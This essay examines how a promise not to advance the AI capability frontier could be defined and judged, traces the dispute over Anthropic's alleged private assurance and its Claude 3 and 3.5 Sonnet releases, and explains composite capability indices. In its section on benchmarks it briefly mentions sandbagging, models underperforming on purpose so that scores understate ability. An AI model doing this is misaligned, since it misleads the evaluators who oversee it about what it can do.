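# Defining what it means to advance the AI capability frontier

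## What a promise not to advance the frontier has to specify

The AI capability frontier is the highest level of ability that any AI model has reached at a given time. A handful of companies build the models at or near it. Some people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI accept that a safety-minded company may be one of them, provided it does not push the frontier further. Such a promise or requirement is a restraint condition. It can be stated in one sentence that people who disagree about most other things can accept. But whether a company has kept it depends on choices the sentence leaves open, such as whose models the company's own are compared with, and whether a model counts before anyone outside the company has used it.

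Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described the dilemma behind the restraint condition in its strategy statement, *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It argued that much safety research needs large models, because the most serious problems may arise only in systems near human level and some safety methods do not work on small models. But a company that builds strong models for this research may also speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. A company may also want strong models for the influence they bring. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company can pull its rivals harder towards better safety practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". A restraint condition is meant to keep the research and some of the influence while avoiding the acceleration.

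### How developers make and measure models

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data. The training procedure corrects its errors by adjusting its weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside the network. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers shape how the model reasons and acts by training it further on selected examples or by using reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They then connect it to other software, such as a chat interface or the "scaffolding" that lets a model plan and use tools. Finally, they deploy it. Deployment is internal when the lab uses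 the model for its own work, and external when customers or the public use it. Release, in the report's sense, means giving others access to the model itself, either as downloadable weights or through an interface to the developer's servers.

The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for an international summit in 2023, reported that the vast majority of computation went into pretraining, where a model learned most of its core capabilities. By 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* found that improvements came increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. A lab can therefore make a model much stronger half a year after it finishes pretraining. Better prompts and tools can also raise performance cheaply without changing the weights. Any claim about a model's capability therefore has to specify a version of the model, a set of tools and an amount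 of computation per answer.

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, roughly defines a benchmark as a standardised test that scores models so that people can compare them with one another and over time. The Forum lists several ways a comparison can go wrong. The testers may prompt two models differently, or one model may have seen the test questions in its training data. A low score may reflect a refusal to answer or deliberate underperformance ("sandbagging") rather than a lack of ability. A benchmark also stops separating the best models once they get nearly everything right. A composite index, which estimates a single score from many benchmarks, reduces some of these problems. It cannot remove the unevenness of current models, which excel at some hard tasks and fail at some easy ones.

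A frontier lab is a company that develops models at or near the frontier. The UK government named OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic as examples in 2023. Two official definitions of a frontier model from the same year differ on the point that matters for a promise not to advance the frontier.

### Two definitions from 2023

On 26 July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (2023) announced the Frontier Model Forum and defined "frontier models" as large, versatile machine-learning systems that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Three months later, guidance for the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) used almost the same definition, but for general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models at the time.

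A lab that trains a model exactly as good as its best rival's has built a frontier model under the British definition but not under the Forum's. If the lab had promised never to build a frontier model, whether it broke the promise would depend only on whether the definition included the word "match". A promise not to *advance* the frontier is more naturally read as covering only models that exceed the best existing one, because matching that model doesn't raise the highest level of ability. Someone worried mainly about racing might still want to forbid matching, on the grounds that a leader with a close rival has less room to slow down.

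The companies needed a membership rule and the government needed a scope for a meeting, so neither text was written to check whether a promise had been kept. Read strictly, the Forum's rule was awkward even for deciding membership, because members had to develop and deploy frontier models, and at most one of the four founders could have had a model better than all the others at any given time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* now defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others "widely deployed for at least 12 months", judged on conventional benchmarks or on assessments of high-risk capabilities. The Forum deliberately broadened the definition to let more organisations take part, and a lab can now trail the leader by most of a year and still build frontier models.

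The newer rule has a kind of measurement and a dated comparison, both of which the 2023 texts lacked. The UK government more or less admitted the gap at the time and said it was still working to identify where the frontier was. Its wording has lasted anyway, and the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes frontier AI as a term sometimes used for AI that "matches or exceeds" the most advanced systems.

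### The five parts of a definition

A restraint condition that somebody could actually apply needs five parts: a measure M, a baseline B, a margin d, a triggering event e, and a judge. With these in place the test is one line:

The lab advances the frontier at event e if M(model) > B + d.

The measure assigns each model a number, which might be a benchmark score, a composite index or the amount of computation used in training. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from August 2026, suggests something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite index, ideally with some private benchmarks added to make it harder for companies to game.

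The promise has to specify a baseline that a model must beat to count as an advance. Candidates include the best model that a rival has released, the best model anywhere whether released or not, a fixed score, and the ability of human experts. A baseline made of rivals' models rises as they improve, so a lab that waits long enough can release the same model without exceeding it. Waiting makes no difference if the baseline is a fixed score. The promise also has to specify whether the lab's own earlier models count. Suppose a lab already leads and releases a cheaper model that beats every rival but falls short of its own best. The release is an advance over rivals' models but not over all existing models. The choice between public and private baselines came up early, in a forum discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*. A commenter recalled an Anthropic employee saying that the company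 wanted to stay near the front of the pack but not at the actual front. The commenter thought Claude looked like an advance on the public state of the art, which would fit that aim only if the comparison was with other labs' private models.

Some margin is necessary because scores are noisy. If the margin d is zero, a lead of a tenth of a point counts as an advance, even if a second run of the same test would reverse it. A large margin avoids this but lets the lab repeatedly lead by a little without breaking its promise. The margin can also be negative. A promise to stay "near the front but not at it" sets d below zero, so the lab breaks it by coming too close. The British "match" also needs a tolerance, because two models almost never get identical scores on a fine scale and someone has to decide how close counts as level.

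The triggering event determines which act the test applies to, and therefore the date on which to measure the baseline. It could be the end of training, the start of internal use, access for a few customers, public release, or the publication of a method. These events can be far apart in time. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and at first kept it for safety research, so a condition on training would have applied much earlier than a condition on public release. The AI Futures Project proposals use several triggers. One proposal would temporarily pause improvements to frontier models, including internal ones. Another would restrict use by allowing companies to automate AI research only with models that finished training at least some months earlier, perhaps nine.

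The promise also has to name a judge to run the tests and announce the result. The choice of judge affects the inequality because the value of M depends on how hard the judge tries to bring out what the model can do. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and said that the company then calling for a slower pace was also winning the race. Amodei favours embedded evaluators with employee-like access to the companies, and the AI Futures Project would use outside auditors or the government. The judge's access also limits which trigger the promise can use, since a judge who sees only released models cannot enforce a condition on training.

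An invented case shows how much the result depends on each part of the promise. In June, a lab called Alder gives forty business customers access to a new model, which an outside evaluator scores at 153 on a composite index. The best released model from its only rival, Birch, scores 150. The agreed margin is 2 points, and the agreed trigger is first access for any customer. Alder's 3-point lead exceeds the margin, so it has advanced the frontier. Each later row of the table changes one part and keeps the other four, except that scores are restated in new units when the measure changes.

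| Part changed | New choice | Test | Has Alder advanced the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | As described | 153 > 150 + 2 | Yes |
| Measure | A mathematics benchmark: Alder 61%, Birch 64% | 61 > 64 + 2 is false | No |
| Baseline | Birch's best model, released or not, at 156 | 153 > 156 + 2 is false | No |
| Margin | 5 points | 153 > 150 + 5 is false | No |
| Triggering event | Public release in September, after Birch has released a model at 154 | 153 > 154 + 2 is false | No |
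| Judge | Alder's own staff, who test with fewer tools and get 151 | 151 > 150 + 2 is false | No |

If Alder promised only that "we will not advance the frontier", it can pick whichever of these rows suits it after the fact without lying. A critic can do the same to argue that Alder broke its promise, for instance by citing the one benchmark on which an otherwise weaker model comes out ahead. The judge's row is perhaps the most troubling, because a lab has a strong reason to get a high score out of a model it wants to sell, but a reason to stop trying early when it is under a restraint condition.

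### Holding a position, moving the frontier and speeding it up

Even a fully specified test may test the wrong thing. F(t) is the highest value of M that any model has reached by time t. A lab is *at* the frontier if its best model scores F(t) or close to it. The lab *moves* the frontier if its new model raises F. It *speeds up* the frontier if F rises faster than it would have without the lab.

A lab can move the frontier without changing how fast it rises afterwards. Suppose the frontier rises by one point a month, and Alder releases a model three points above it. If Birch carries on as planned, it reaches the same level three months later and continues from there. Alder has moved the frontier and brought that level of ability forward by three months, but the frontier then follows its old path. If Birch instead panics, cuts its testing short and doubles its spending, the frontier may start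 to rise by a point and a half a month, and Alder has changed the rate. A lab that never leads, and so passes the one-line test at every release, can also change the rate by publishing a training method that the leader adopts or by following so closely that the leader is afraid to wait.

People who talk about restraint do not always mean the same thing. Anthropic explained in 2023 that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable because it did not want "to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", which is about speed. The AI Futures Project takes pacing the frontier to mean moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed within a jurisdiction. That is about dates, and it applies to whichever company develops them.

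The one-line test detects whether a model moves the frontier, provided that the baseline includes every model that counts towards F. With a negative margin, it can also check whether a lab stays behind the frontier. It cannot measure a change in the rate of progress, because that requires an estimate of what the other labs would have done otherwise, which a score taken at a single event doesn't contain. A causal claim like Amodei's, that being ahead accelerates the field, would link a lab's position to the rate. If most of the acceleration comes from being ahead, limiting a lab's lead is a reasonable proxy for limiting its effect. If it comes mostly from published methods, or from the money that a strong second-place lab attracts, a lab could keep its promise and still accelerate the field.

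## What Anthropic said about the frontier and how its releases were read

People dispute whether Anthropic ever committed to not advancing the AI capability frontier. Two people remember Amodei describing such a commitment in private. Others who knew the company well don't remember one, and even critics have not found it in a published text. Most of the private recollections date from March 2024 or later, when a new Claude model had given people a reason to care about the wording.

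### What Anthropic said in public

The main published text is *Core views on AI safety*, dated 8 March 2023. It sets out the safety-minded lab's dilemma and gives one example of Anthropic's own restraint. Anthropic had kept the first Claude for safety research, and began deploying it once "the gap between it and the public state of the art" had become smaller.

If the example is read as a rule, it has a baseline (the best public model) and a triggering event (deployment), but no margin. Anthropic did not say how big the gap had been or how small it needed to get, and "smaller" could mean that Claude was still ahead when customers first got it. The company also did not promise to treat later models the same way. It did plan to make public commitments to develop models past a given capability threshold only if it could meet certain safety standards. A lab can keep such commitments while leading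 everyone else, as long as its safeguards are good enough.

Some readers at the time gave Anthropic credit for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT, the OpenAI chatbot that set off the public AI boom in late 2022. A commenter in the discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* doubted that the delay had achieved much, because OpenAI employees had apparently learned what Claude could do. The commenter guessed there was about a 30% chance that OpenAI built ChatGPT largely because someone had seen or heard about a Claude demonstration. If so, Anthropic sped up its main rival even without releasing Claude.

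On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Amodei said that "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or building models far bigger than other organisations', and that Anthropic should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that Anthropic "didn't cause the big acceleration" of the preceding months, and that once it had happened the company did a lot "to stay on the frontier". Critics later cited both interviews as evidence that Anthropic had meant to stay slightly behind. A defender replied that both were compatible with releasing a model on a par with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model, a year after GPT-4 came out. The defender seems right about the literal wording. "Reasonably close" does suggest a lab that is not in front, but Amodei was describing what the company should do, and set no limit on future releases.

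### Two recollections of a private assurance

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, believed after talking to Amodei that the company had made a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Moskovitz's post is no longer up, but other people copied its wording, including a commenter on *Anthropic AI made the right call*, an April 2024 post on LessWrong, a forum used by many people who work on AI risk. Commenters did not know when the conversation took place, and one asked whether it was before or after September 2023, when Anthropic published its first formal safety policy.

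The other account comes from Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, who described a long talk with Amodei in late October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT appeared. Gwern's description is in *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4*, the LessWrong thread of March 2024 where most of the dispute took place. Gwern understood the policy to be that Anthropic would invest heavily in scaling and build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would give outsiders access only to "second-best models". It would wait for somebody else to raise the level of publicly available models and then catch up. Gwern thought the first two generations of Claude fitted this policy. Claude 2 could take in more text at once than any other decent model available, but it was substantially weaker than GPT-4.

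In both accounts, the limit applied to what Anthropic released, not to what it trained. Gwern's version ruled out releasing a model even slightly better than every rival's, while Moskovitz's ruled out only a meaningful lead. Nobody has reported Amodei saying how big a lead would be meaningful.

Two accounts of similar assurances from the same chief executive are better evidence than one. But Gwern wrote about the conversation about seventeen months later, in a thread where others were already describing the same impression, and his wording may have drifted towards theirs. There is also weaker testimony to the same effect. Another commenter in the thread had heard people at or close to Anthropic make statements of the "We won't advance the state of the art" type, but hadn't asked for specifics. According to a footnote in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a June 2024 forum post that shares its title with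 a Claude model, Anthropic employee Zac Hatfield-Dodds said the company wanted to avoid "making things worse (advancing capabilities, race dynamics, etc)". However, an employee can sincerely want to avoid something that the company hasn't ruled out.

### People who remember no promise

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who joined Anthropic in 2023, gave the fullest contrary account. Before joining, Hubinger had tried to work out the company's strategy and never got the impression that it would refuse to advance the state of the art. In *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4*, Hubinger wrote that the strategy was "more amorphous than that" and that the company would think carefully about when to release models and would advance capabilities to do safety work. In the later thread under *Anthropic AI made the right call*, Hubinger added that senior staff had never mentioned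 such a promise during years of regular contact before Hubinger took the job. Hubinger had heard of it only once, from an outsider who had heard it from another outsider.

A critic replied that a different Anthropic employee remembered the idea as widespread in 2022. After seeing the employee's words privately, Hubinger disputed the critic's description. Hubinger wrote that staff certainly talked about timing releases carefully, but that these were "not commitments, just general thoughts about strategy", and that the rest was an honest miscommunication that had grown through a "game of telephone". The critic offered to bet against this explanation.

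Hubinger's testimony is good evidence against the claim that Anthropic's staff routinely promised to stay behind the frontier. It is much weaker evidence against Moskovitz's and Gwern's accounts, since Hubinger was not present for either conversation. All the accounts could also be accurate, because they differ mostly over what counts as a commitment. A chief executive who describes current thinking to an investor without saying it is provisional can leave the investor believing in a commitment that colleagues never heard of.

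Another participant, writing as LawrenceC, remembered the wording differently. LawrenceC wrote that there had been "some atmosphere" of an intention to stay *behind* the frontier, but that the actual statements were closer to staying *on* it. The difference matters because staying on the frontier limits how far a lab may fall back but not how far it may go ahead.

| Version | What it limits | Does a narrow lead at launch break it? |
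|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz | Launches that "meaningfully" advance the frontier | Only if a narrow lead counts as meaningful |
| Gwern | Outside access to anything better than second-best | Yes |
| LawrenceC | Falling behind | No |
| Hubinger | Nothing fixed, though the lab thinks hard about timing | No |

The Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's formal safety policy of September 2023, ties the development and release of stronger models to the safety measures the company has in place. It did not settle which version was right, because its wording allows two readings. Some commenters took it as a clear statement that the company was willing to lead if it could do so safely. One critic, who believed in the older promise when reading the policy, took it to mean that Anthropic would scale responsibly to the extent that it scaled at all, "which will remain at or behind the frontier". If the policy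 replaced an earlier limit, Anthropic did not announce the change in terms this critic could recognise.

In a leaked pitch deck, Anthropic told potential investors that whichever companies trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get "too far ahead" for rivals to catch them later. A critic in the March 2024 thread took this as evidence of a race to build human-level AI, and thought that either the investors or Moskovitz must have heard something untrue. Gwern saw no direct contradiction, because a lab can be too far ahead to catch without releasing its best model. If the two leading labs hold improvements in reserve, a newcomer can expect that spending $10 billion to catch up would lead them to cut prices or release those improvements, so it may never try. The critic found it hard to believe that investors would put in billions if the company had also promised never to sell a clearly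 better product than its main competitor. This dispute depends on the word "launch", because the sentence in the deck is about training. It would flatly contradict a promise not to train the best model, but it is only in tension with a promise about releases.

### Claude 3 and the choice of GPT-4

Anthropic released the Claude 3 family on 4 March 2024. Its announcement said that Opus, the largest of the three models, outperformed its peers on most common benchmarks and was "leading the frontier of general intelligence". Anthropic also hypothesised that being at the frontier was the most effective way to steer AI development towards good outcomes. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024), the technical report published with the models, reports "state-of-the-art results" for Opus on several tests. In a press report that Slashdot carried, Amodei said that Opus "seems to outperform everyone".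 In *Claude 3*, the programmer Simon Willison called the claim "a really big deal" because no other model had consistently beaten GPT-4 in the year since its release, though he noted that the scores were Anthropic's own.

Anthropic's comparison table for Claude 3 used scores for the original March 2023 version of GPT-4 on nearly every test. OpenAI had since released GPT-4 Turbo, and Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that engineers had reported higher scores for it. On launch day, Tolga Bilge complained about an "interesting advertising choice" in a post that appears in ITC.ua's *Anthropic forgot to mention in the Claude 3 announcement that they compared*. Bilge pointed out that the November 2023 version of Turbo beat Opus on every benchmark where a direct comparison was possible.

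On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, whether Opus was ahead depended on which version of GPT-4 it was compared with. Opus solved 84.9% of the problems. According to the figures in the LessWrong thread, that was about 18 points better than the original GPT-4 and 2.9 points worse than the November Turbo. On MMLU, a broad test of undergraduate knowledge, Opus led even the original GPT-4 by only 0.4 points. Some of Turbo's lead may have come from prompting, because the engineers who produced its scores had tuned their prompts and worked examples to get the most out of the model.

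By contrast, Opus had a clear lead on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which people with doctorates in the subject score roughly 65% to 75%. Opus got about half of them right on a single attempt, well ahead of the GPT-4 version in Anthropic's table, which for this test dated from June 2023. Nobody in the thread had a score for Turbo. The opening post said it was plausible that Opus beat every version of GPT-4 on this test by a wide margin, but still concluded that Claude 3 was arguably not pushing the frontier.

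Commenters ran their own tests. On 267 word-grouping puzzles from the *New York Times*, GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0 and Opus 27.3. A commenter building a different benchmark found Opus very slightly better than Turbo. LawrenceC first wrote that Claude 3 "does not substantially advance" the frontier. After using it in place of GPT-4 for a full day, LawrenceC stood by that sentence but added that Opus was advancing the frontier "at least a little", with advantages in coding and mathematical reasoning that the benchmarks had missed.

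LawrenceC also argued that releasing a model comparable to what OpenAI had sold a year earlier seemed compatible with staying behind the frontier, because OpenAI had kept scaling up and would no doubt soon release something stronger. This argument works only if the frontier includes models that a rival is still building or has not yet released. Outsiders cannot check such a baseline, and it differs from the "public state of the art" that Anthropic had used in 2023 to explain the first Claude's release.

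A critic in the thread argued that Anthropic had misled people either way. If Opus did not beat its peers, the announcement was misleading, and if it did, the company had gone back on what it had let people believe. This argument is strong against Gwern's version of the promise but weaker against Moskovitz's. A defender wrote that to "meaningfully advance the frontier" was quite different from slightly pushing the envelope "while creating marketing hype". On this view, Opus could be slightly better than any other model on sale, and the advertising could be true by the usual standards of advertising, without Anthropic breaking its promise.

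Commenters on *Anthropic AI made the right call* disagreed about how much Anthropic's marketing should count. One was willing to treat it as not really representing the company. Another answered that nobody can hold an organisation to anything if its public statements are not evidence, and that enforcement has to begin, at the latest, when it publicly claims to have done what it promised not to do. The reply is persuasive as a rule for future promises. A company that has promised not to lead should not advertise that it leads, and it can withdraw the claim if it is false. But the marketing is poor evidence about Opus, because Anthropic chose the baseline.

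The post defended the release on other grounds, chiefly that a second strong lab splits investment that would otherwise go to OpenAI. Others doubted that the release would speed up the race much. Logan Riggs argued in *Was releasing Claude 3 net-negative* that Claude 3 was not far enough ahead to push OpenAI into drastic changes, and a commenter on *Anthropic announces new S.O.T.A. Claude 3* thought that a small lead on "cherry picked metrics" a year after GPT-4 was not a major accelerant. Most respondents to a LessWrong poll did not think the release had increased the risk from AI. One of the critics said the poll should not be read as approval, because a release can break a promise even if it does no harm.

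Some commenters thought the promise had always been too implausible to believe. One wrote that no company with hundreds of staff and billions of dollars of investment would hold back its best work for long. Another critic had also expected Anthropic to break the commitment, but pointed out that investors and early collaborators had believed in it, and that the company was founded before the commercial boom, when such restraint looked more feasible. The difficulty of keeping such a promise is some reason to doubt that a careful executive made it, but a stronger reason to doubt that the company would keep it.

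### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the missing definition

Anthropic released its next model on 20 June 2024, less than four months later. In the launch announcement, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the company wrote that the model "raises the industry bar for intelligence" and outperformed competitors' models on a wide range of evaluations. The model solved 64% of the problems on an internal test of fixing and extending real software, compared with 38% for Opus. Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum* also compares it with rivals' models of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 90.8% on a test of reading charts, where the next best model in the table scored 87.2%, and 95.2% on a test of understanding documents, where the next best scored 93.1%.

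Because the table included up-to-date rivals, the company's defenders could no longer say that it had beaten only an old GPT-4, and they had to rely on the word "meaningfully". One commenter on the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* could imagine people at Anthropic believing, "especially with a sprinkle of motivated reasoning", that they were keeping the commitment, because the model only slightly advanced the public state of the art and was nothing like the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If only a full-generation jump counts as meaningful, a lab could lead with every release for years without breaking its promise. Fortune (2024) reported on the same launch that AI companies were struggling to stand out from one another for more than a few weeks. One could reasonably say that such a short lead is not meaningful, but that judgment depends on how fast rivals respond, which nobody knows on launch day.

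Another commenter allowed that Anthropic might have an internal definition of "not meaningfully advancing" that fitted the release, but thought Anthropic should get no credit for a definition it had not explained. A third advised that if nobody could sue over a lab's commitment or get a regulator to impose a fine, it should be treated as a statement of what the lab currently intended to do "unless it's hard or costly". The post was milder, describing the 2022 mood as real but "not a hard public commitment" and accepting that Anthropic might reasonably not consider itself bound. It criticized the company for not clarifying the matter after months of public confusion.

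A commenter on the same post reported asking Anthropic privately whether it had a policy of not releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. According to the commenter, the company said no and added that it believed Claude 3 had been "noticeably beyond the state of the art" when it came out. If the report is accurate, Anthropic rated Opus more highly than its defenders had in March, and it didn't need their argument that Opus had not really led. The answer doesn't settle whether Moskovitz's and Gwern's accounts are right, since Anthropic could have described such a policy in 2022 and not had one in 2024.

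The commenter also explained why the Responsible Scaling Policy is in tension with the old assurance. Under the policy, Anthropic decides whether a model is safe to release by the harm it could do, regardless of what other companies have released. The aim is to stop labs from using each other's dangerous models as an excuse to release their own. A promise to release only second-best models, by contrast, allows Anthropic to release a model once a rival has launched a better one.

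### The argument after 2024

The dispute returned in 2025 with few new facts. One critic, who compiled Anthropic's statements and actions late that year, reported that Nishad Singh, another early investor and a former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had formed the same impression as Moskovitz. This adds a third person, but only secondhand. The critic wrote that Anthropic's releases now routinely pushed the frontier, and asked the company to either say its policy had changed or explain how its plans fit the old one.

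Another critic had raised Moskovitz's belief with several Anthropic employees at a social event. Some of them replied that the limit had never been an explicit commitment and might have described "our de facto strategic priorities at the time". This is close to what Hubinger had written in 2024 but concedes a little more, because if the company did follow such a priority for a while, an investor could have been told about it accurately. The critic listed several possible explanations, including over-eager listeners, poor communication, an unannounced change of mind, deliberate vagueness and a lie. Even the innocent ones seemed serious to this critic, because an executive raising huge sums for a dangerous technology should not mislead a major backer by accident.

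The surviving accounts do not establish which explanation is right. If the commenter who asked about the policy reported the exchange correctly, Anthropic knew about the confusion by mid-2024 at the latest. Another commenter argued in spring 2024 that a company that benefits from seeming cautious has some duty to look for and correct such misunderstandings, even if it didn't cause them. A private reply to one person does not meet that standard.

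By 2026 hardly anyone questioned whether Anthropic was at the frontier. Karpf described it as winning the race, and Amodei was writing about what a company in the lead should do. That November, he proposed measures that would apply to all frontier labs through legislation, including a waiting period before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

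## Leads on benchmarks and composite indices

People on both sides of the Claude 3 dispute could point to a test that supported them. This often happens when two strong models are close, which is one reason to be wary of a restraint condition that names a single benchmark. Another is that even a benchmark everyone accepts may be useful for only a few months.

### Why one benchmark is a poor measure

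FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, sorted into tiers, that the research group Epoch AI uses to test new models. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, scored 88%, 13 points ahead of GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. No later model, however strong, could beat Fable 5 by 13 points on the same test, because only 12 points were left. A lab that had promised not to lead by more than 13 points on this benchmark could no longer have broken its promise.

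The last few points on a benchmark may not mean much, because some benchmarks contain wrong or ambiguous answers that put the highest attainable score below 100%. When Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026, it graded one as verified and three as flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

A lab may also score highly because test questions leaked, or because it ran the benchmark repeatedly during development and kept the changes that raised its score. The usual defence is to keep most of the questions private. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) published only 112 of the 544 questions in *Humanity's First Exam* for this reason, but they all work for Google, whose models compete on the test. A rival bound by a restraint condition might reasonably want somebody else to hold the questions.

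Scores also depend on how the tester runs the model. *Humanity's First Exam* consists of questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. At the highest reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% on the main measure of reliability and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 85.8%. At a low reasoning setting, Astra lost between 18 and 20 points while Neon's score barely changed, so Neon led by more than ten points.

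The number of attempts allowed can also change the ranking. Astra led its sibling model, GPT-6.2 Sol, by half a point on a single attempt but trailed it by half a point when one success in four attempts was enough. Both gaps are well within the error bars, but a promise about benchmark performance still has to specify the number of attempts, the tools and the reasoning budget.

### How a composite index combines many tests

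*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for putting models and benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI uses it to produce the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method resembles item response theory, a statistical technique for exams that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. However, it uses a model's overall score on each benchmark, because results for individual questions are often unavailable.

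The core of the method is one equation:

expected score = σ(a × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope. The function σ is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. If capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. A benchmark with a steep slope goes from nearly impossible to nearly solved over a narrow range of capability.

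The curve shows why leads on single benchmarks are hard to interpret. Ho and colleagues estimated a capability of 2.65 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2.51 for its earlier model o3. On a hypothetical benchmark with a slope of 4 and a difficulty of 2.5, the equation predicts scores of about 65% and 51%. If the difficulty is 1.5 instead, it predicts 99.0% and 98.3%. The same difference in capability produces a lead of about 14 points on the harder benchmark and less than a point on the easier one.

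Nobody runs every model on every benchmark. The data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but included only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairs. The method compensates for the missing scores by using overlaps between models' results. Suppose model A has scores on benchmarks 1 and 2, and model B has scores on benchmarks 2 and 3. Their scores on benchmark 2 can be compared directly, and B's two scores show how hard benchmark 3 is relative to benchmark 2. This puts A and benchmark 3 on the same scale, even though A was never tested on benchmark 3. Ho and colleagues dropped any model with three or fewer scores because its position on the scale would be too uncertain.

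A program estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. It starts with every capability and difficulty at zero and every slope at one, then adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. Many solutions would fit equally well, because the predictions stay the same if we add the same number to every C and D, or divide every C and D by a constant and multiply every slope by it. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the difficulty of one old benchmark, WinoGrande, at zero and its slope at one. For the ECI, Epoch rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and because this scale is arbitrary, only differences between scores are meaningful.

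Ho and colleagues computed error bars by moving one model's capability away from its best estimate until the overall error of the fit had grown by 5%. The bars show how tightly the data constrain the estimate, but they don't give a probability that the true value lies inside them. The public ECI tables give lower and upper confidence bounds for each model. Epoch AI lists Claude Fable 5 at 161.0, with bounds of 158.2 and 169.2. The interval extends much further up than down, probably because a model that gets nearly everything right on most tests could be considerably stronger without scoring much higher.

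The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues accept that this is false, but they found that the number predicts scores fairly well, explaining 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 results. The errors follow a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that uses images. The autumn 2026 scores show the same unevenness. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led the ECI with 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. When Lee used only the software benchmarks, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164.

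The weights are also partly arbitrary. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight in the fit, although the questions haven't changed. Whoever picks the benchmarks therefore has some influence over who leads.

Even so, an index is a big improvement on the evidence that people had in 2024. Ho and colleagues put Claude 3 Opus at 1.67 and the original GPT-4 at 1.60. By their estimate, the frontier was rising by about 0.55 units a year, so Opus's lead was worth roughly a month and a half of progress. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led OpenAI's GPT-4o by 1.81 to 1.77, or less than a month of progress. If "meaningfully" advancing the frontier required even a three-month lead over these rivals, neither launch met that standard. The comparison can't settle the argument about GPT-4 Turbo, because that model isn't on the paper's list of notable models.

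### The November 2026 test

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Two days later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that it had scored 174 on the ECI, beating the previous record of 169, set by GPT-6 Astra. Epoch had estimated in September that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, so a 5-point lead equals about four months of improvement at that rate.

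Whether this counts as an advance depends on the margin and on how the judge handles uncertainty. The table uses public release as the trigger and 169 as the baseline. Its last two columns assume that both models have intervals as wide as Fable 5's, which runs from about 3 points below its score to 8 points above.

| Margin | Trend equivalent | Headline scores: 174 against 169 | Fable 5.2's lower bound (171) against 169 | Fable 5.2's lower bound (171) against Astra's upper bound (177) |
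|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | None | Advance | Advance | No advance |
| 3 points | 2.6 months | Advance | No advance | No advance |
| 10 points | 8.6 months | No advance | No advance | No advance |

The standard in the last column is very demanding. With intervals this wide, a model would need a lead of more than 11 points to meet it, even with no margin. That is more than nine months of progress at the trend rate, so a lab could stay far ahead of everyone for most of a year without a finding against it. The standard is also statistically too strict, because two models that took many of the same tests share some errors, which partly cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. A judge should ask for the uncertainty of the *difference*, which the separate intervals don't provide.

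The baseline can also change after a model's launch. Epoch fits all the scores together, so new results can change the score of a model that nobody has retested. GPT-6 Astra's score went from 166 in Lee's analysis to 169 by November, and Fable 5.1's went from 164 to 166. Comparing Fable 5.2's 174 with Astra's original 166 would give an 8-point lead, but the two scores come from different editions of the index. A restraint condition needs to specify an edition, or a date on which the judge freezes the scores. Otherwise, a lab that met the condition at launch could be found to have broken it a month later because the scores had changed.

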